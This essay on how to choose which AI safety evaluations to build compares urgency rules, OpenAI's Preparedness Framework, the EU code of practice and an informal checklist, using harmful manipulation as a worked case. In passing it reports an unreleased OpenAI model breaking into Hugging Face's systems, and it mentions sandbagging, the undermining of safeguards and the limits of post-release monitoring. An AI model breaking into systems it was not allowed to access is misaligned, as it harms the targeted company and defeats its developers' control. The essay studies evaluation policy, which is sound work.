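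The remedy, as with a company's unchecked test, is to let a quick result justify caution but not an irreversible step. OpenAI came close to this with Astra, a model it had not yet released. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said that evaluations from the previous few days, together with expert assessments, meant OpenAI could not rule out critical hacking abilities. OpenAI still had only "preliminary evidence" on 18 August, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but it had already paused some training and other work related to Astra.

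On 1 September, after more testing, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the threshold. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The quick evaluation was useful because OpenAI treated its uncertainty as a reason to stop. But this is one case, and the early results were alarming. A company is more likely to over-trust a quick test when the results are good, as OpenAI did before releasing its sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

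### When safeguards may be worth more than tests

If people can already see a harm, money may do more good if spent on safeguards than on tests, as in the earlier example of the bank. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and EU rules, makes a similar argument about manipulation. It says many of these risks are best handled by measures such as monitoring after release, rather than by model evaluations before it. This makes some sense, because an influence campaign might use hundreds of accounts that each ask for an innocent-looking post. A company that monitors its users may notice the pattern, but a test of single answers would miss it.

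Monitoring works only while the company can see how people use the model, so it offers no protection once someone has downloaded the weights. It can also take a lot of computing power. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. The breach happened in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A company that devotes that much computing power to monitoring should want to know how often it catches what it is meant to catch.

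Finding out whether the safeguard works requires an evaluation. The memo defines evaluations to include tests of safeguards as well as abilities, so the urgency rule can favour a safeguard test. For a visible harm, that will often be the most useful test to build. As with the bank, the safeguard doesn't have to wait for the test.

Saeri and colleagues' survey is only weak evidence of how much safeguards would reduce risk. The experts expected pragmatic measures to cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by almost half. But the survey did not specify the measures, so experts may have imagined different ones, and their answers can't be used to choose between safeguards.

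### When results change nothing

Some people who want strict limits on AI development think that evaluations do more harm than good. A test reduces risk only if someone has to act on a bad result, and these critics see no law that forces companies to do so. They believe that no outside evaluation has ever made a company block or delay a model. They also think that testing each model for danger makes the public prove that the model is unsafe, when the company should have to prove that it is safe. They would rather the money and talent went into campaigning for laws.

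In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht considers evaluations an important part of AI policy but shares some of these concerns. He warns that people easily misread the results and that inaction can become normal. If a series of worrying results leads to no action, the next one may seem less worrying.

Evaluations can change decisions, as they recently did at OpenAI. In August 2026, after assessing Astra's hacking abilities, the company paused some of its work and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, that it had also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The company now requires stronger evidence throughout training that a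 model is aligned, and said that its new requirements slow releases.

These examples show that test results sometimes matter, but they don't refute the critics' narrower claim about outside evaluators. OpenAI ran the tests, set the standards and chose to wait. It can also change the standards. In April 2025 it expected to update its safety framework before any model reached Critical, the framework's highest level. In August 2026 it was still rewriting it, although Astra might already have reached that level. The new version may well be stricter, but the company will have written it with a finished or nearly finished model waiting.

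The critics' point about missing laws is weaker in Europe. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that under the EU's code of practice, companies have to keep assessing and reducing a model's risks until every identified risk is acceptable. This puts the burden of proof on the company, although it also makes the first judgement about what is acceptable. Evaluations can also help with new laws, since lawmakers can more easily require a test that already exists.

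The objection gives planners a reason to favour tests whose results someone has committed to act on. If two tests are equally urgent but a company has publicly promised to delay a release if one of them finds a danger, that one should normally be built first. If nobody will make such a promise about the other, persuading someone to do so may be a better use of the next month than writing test questions.

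### Rules that don't start from urgency

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains one of the most explicit selection rules that any AI company uses. The second version dates from April 2025, and it is the document that OpenAI was rewriting in August 2026. OpenAI tracks an ability closely, testing for it before each major release, if the risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a path from the ability to severe harm.
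- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly undo it.

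Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself qualify as tracked risks. OpenAI also works on threat models and ways to measure risk in five "research categories": long-range autonomy, self-replication, nuclear and radiological weapons, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging (deliberately doing worse on a test). Some of these need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously. Others may cause no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against the tracked risks.

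None of OpenAI's five criteria concerns how soon the harm might come. Under the urgency rule, the lack of a good test is a reason to hurry, but under OpenAI's criteria, a risk that nobody yet knows how to measure can't be tracked and at best becomes a research category. OpenAI's approach is better when nobody knows what a good test would look like, because hurrying would probably produce a bad one. But it could leave a serious risk in research for years with no deadline for a test. Like the reserve described earlier, the research categories direct some effort to risks that are not ready for regular testing.

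The EU's code of practice takes a simpler approach, requiring companies to assess a fixed list of four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other large-scale risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. In the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), companies that sign the code recognise that they will often need at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

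With a fixed list, evaluation developers know years ahead which tests companies will need, and a company can't drop a risk because it is hard to measure. But the list doesn't rank the four risks, so a small institute that can afford one new test this year can't use it to choose which to build.

AI safety researchers have also discussed an informal checklist of four questions for judging ideas for tests rather than risks. The first is whether anyone can measure the test's subject with scientific rigour. A laboratory can measure whether a model solves a hacking task, for example, but a model's effect on the whole economy depends on too many other factors. The second is whether the test would be informative at many levels of ability, since a pass-or-fail test is useful only for the short time when models are close to passing. The third is whether the ability would clearly worry people who aren't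 already afraid of AI, and the fourth is whether the result would lead to a useful response.

This checklist helps catch tests that researchers build mainly because they can. Its third question is the most doubtful. In 2024 it seemed to count against tests of whether AI can automate AI research, because few outsiders would be alarmed by the result. A year later, OpenAI made self-improvement one of its three tracked areas. Public worry helps get a response, but it can lag behind the risk.

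### Harmful manipulation under each rule

The rules mostly agree about cyberattacks but not about harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference.

| Rule | What to do about harmful manipulation |
|---|---|
| Urgency rule | Build a test quickly |
| OpenAI's five criteria | Don't track it |
| EU code of practice | Always assess it |
| Informal checklist | Build a narrow test, if someone will act on it |
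| Experts' severity ratings | No clear answer |

Both of the urgency rule's conditions appear to hold. A reasonable worst case could include interference in an election within a year or two. There is probably no adequate test, since OpenAI describes its approach to assessing manipulation as still in its early stages. Under the rule, the quickest capable developer would therefore start at once.

OpenAI reached the opposite result. An earlier version of its framework tracked persuasion, but the company removed that category in 2025 because persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It did not make persuasion a research category either. OpenAI did not specify which criterion these risks fail to meet, but it argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions.

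Election manipulation seems most likely to fail the severity criterion, because it could do enormous damage without killing thousands of people or causing a financial loss that anyone could calculate. It could also fail on measurability, because an experiment can show that a model changes opinions without showing that it would change an election. The other three criteria look easier to meet. An influence campaign before a vote is a plausible path to harm, and the harm would be hard to undo because officials can rarely rerun an election. Propaganda could count as "net new" because OpenAI's definition includes old harms that AI makes possible at a new scale or a much lower cost.

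Because the EU's list includes manipulation, OpenAI covers it in the governance framework it wrote for regulators. That document also uses a lower bar for severe harm, which includes single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It sets three levels of danger for cyber offence, for weapons and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. A company can therefore meet a duty to assess a risk without having a threshold at which a test result would require it to act.

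The experts' ratings depend on how the survey divides up the subject. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* puts large-scale disinformation in one category, targeted manipulation in another with fraud, and personalised misinformation in a third. Persuasion is also part of "dangerous capabilities", the category the experts gave the highest chance of catastrophe. Disinformation and influence ranked third among the experts' top concerns, chosen by 22.1%, but it was not among the five risks they rated most severe.

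These rules disagree partly because they have different purposes. OpenAI's criteria reserve its strictest process for harms that could be enormous, while the EU's list sets a legal minimum. The urgency rule is for deciding when speed matters, and it sets no minimum size for the harm. But the rules also differ on whether to hurry or wait when a harm is hard to measure, which matters a great deal for manipulation.

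Splitting the risk into parts makes the choice easier. One part is whether talking to a chatbot changes how people intend to vote. A developer could randomly assign volunteers to discuss an election with a model or read an ordinary leaflet, then compare how far their voting intentions move. This measurement works however persuasive the model is, and the election date sets the deadline. The developer would have to decide beforehand how large a shift would lead it to restrict political conversations. This test would satisfy the urgency rule and the checklist and help the developer meet its duty under the EU code, though the risk would probably still fall short of OpenAI's bar for severity.

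A gradual loss of trust in all information is a poor candidate for an urgent test. There is no fixed date, such as an election, by which the test must be ready, and the loss depends on many models and on how people use them over several years. Researchers would learn more by surveying the same people every year. They should start soon, because they can't measure later how much people trusted information before the change.
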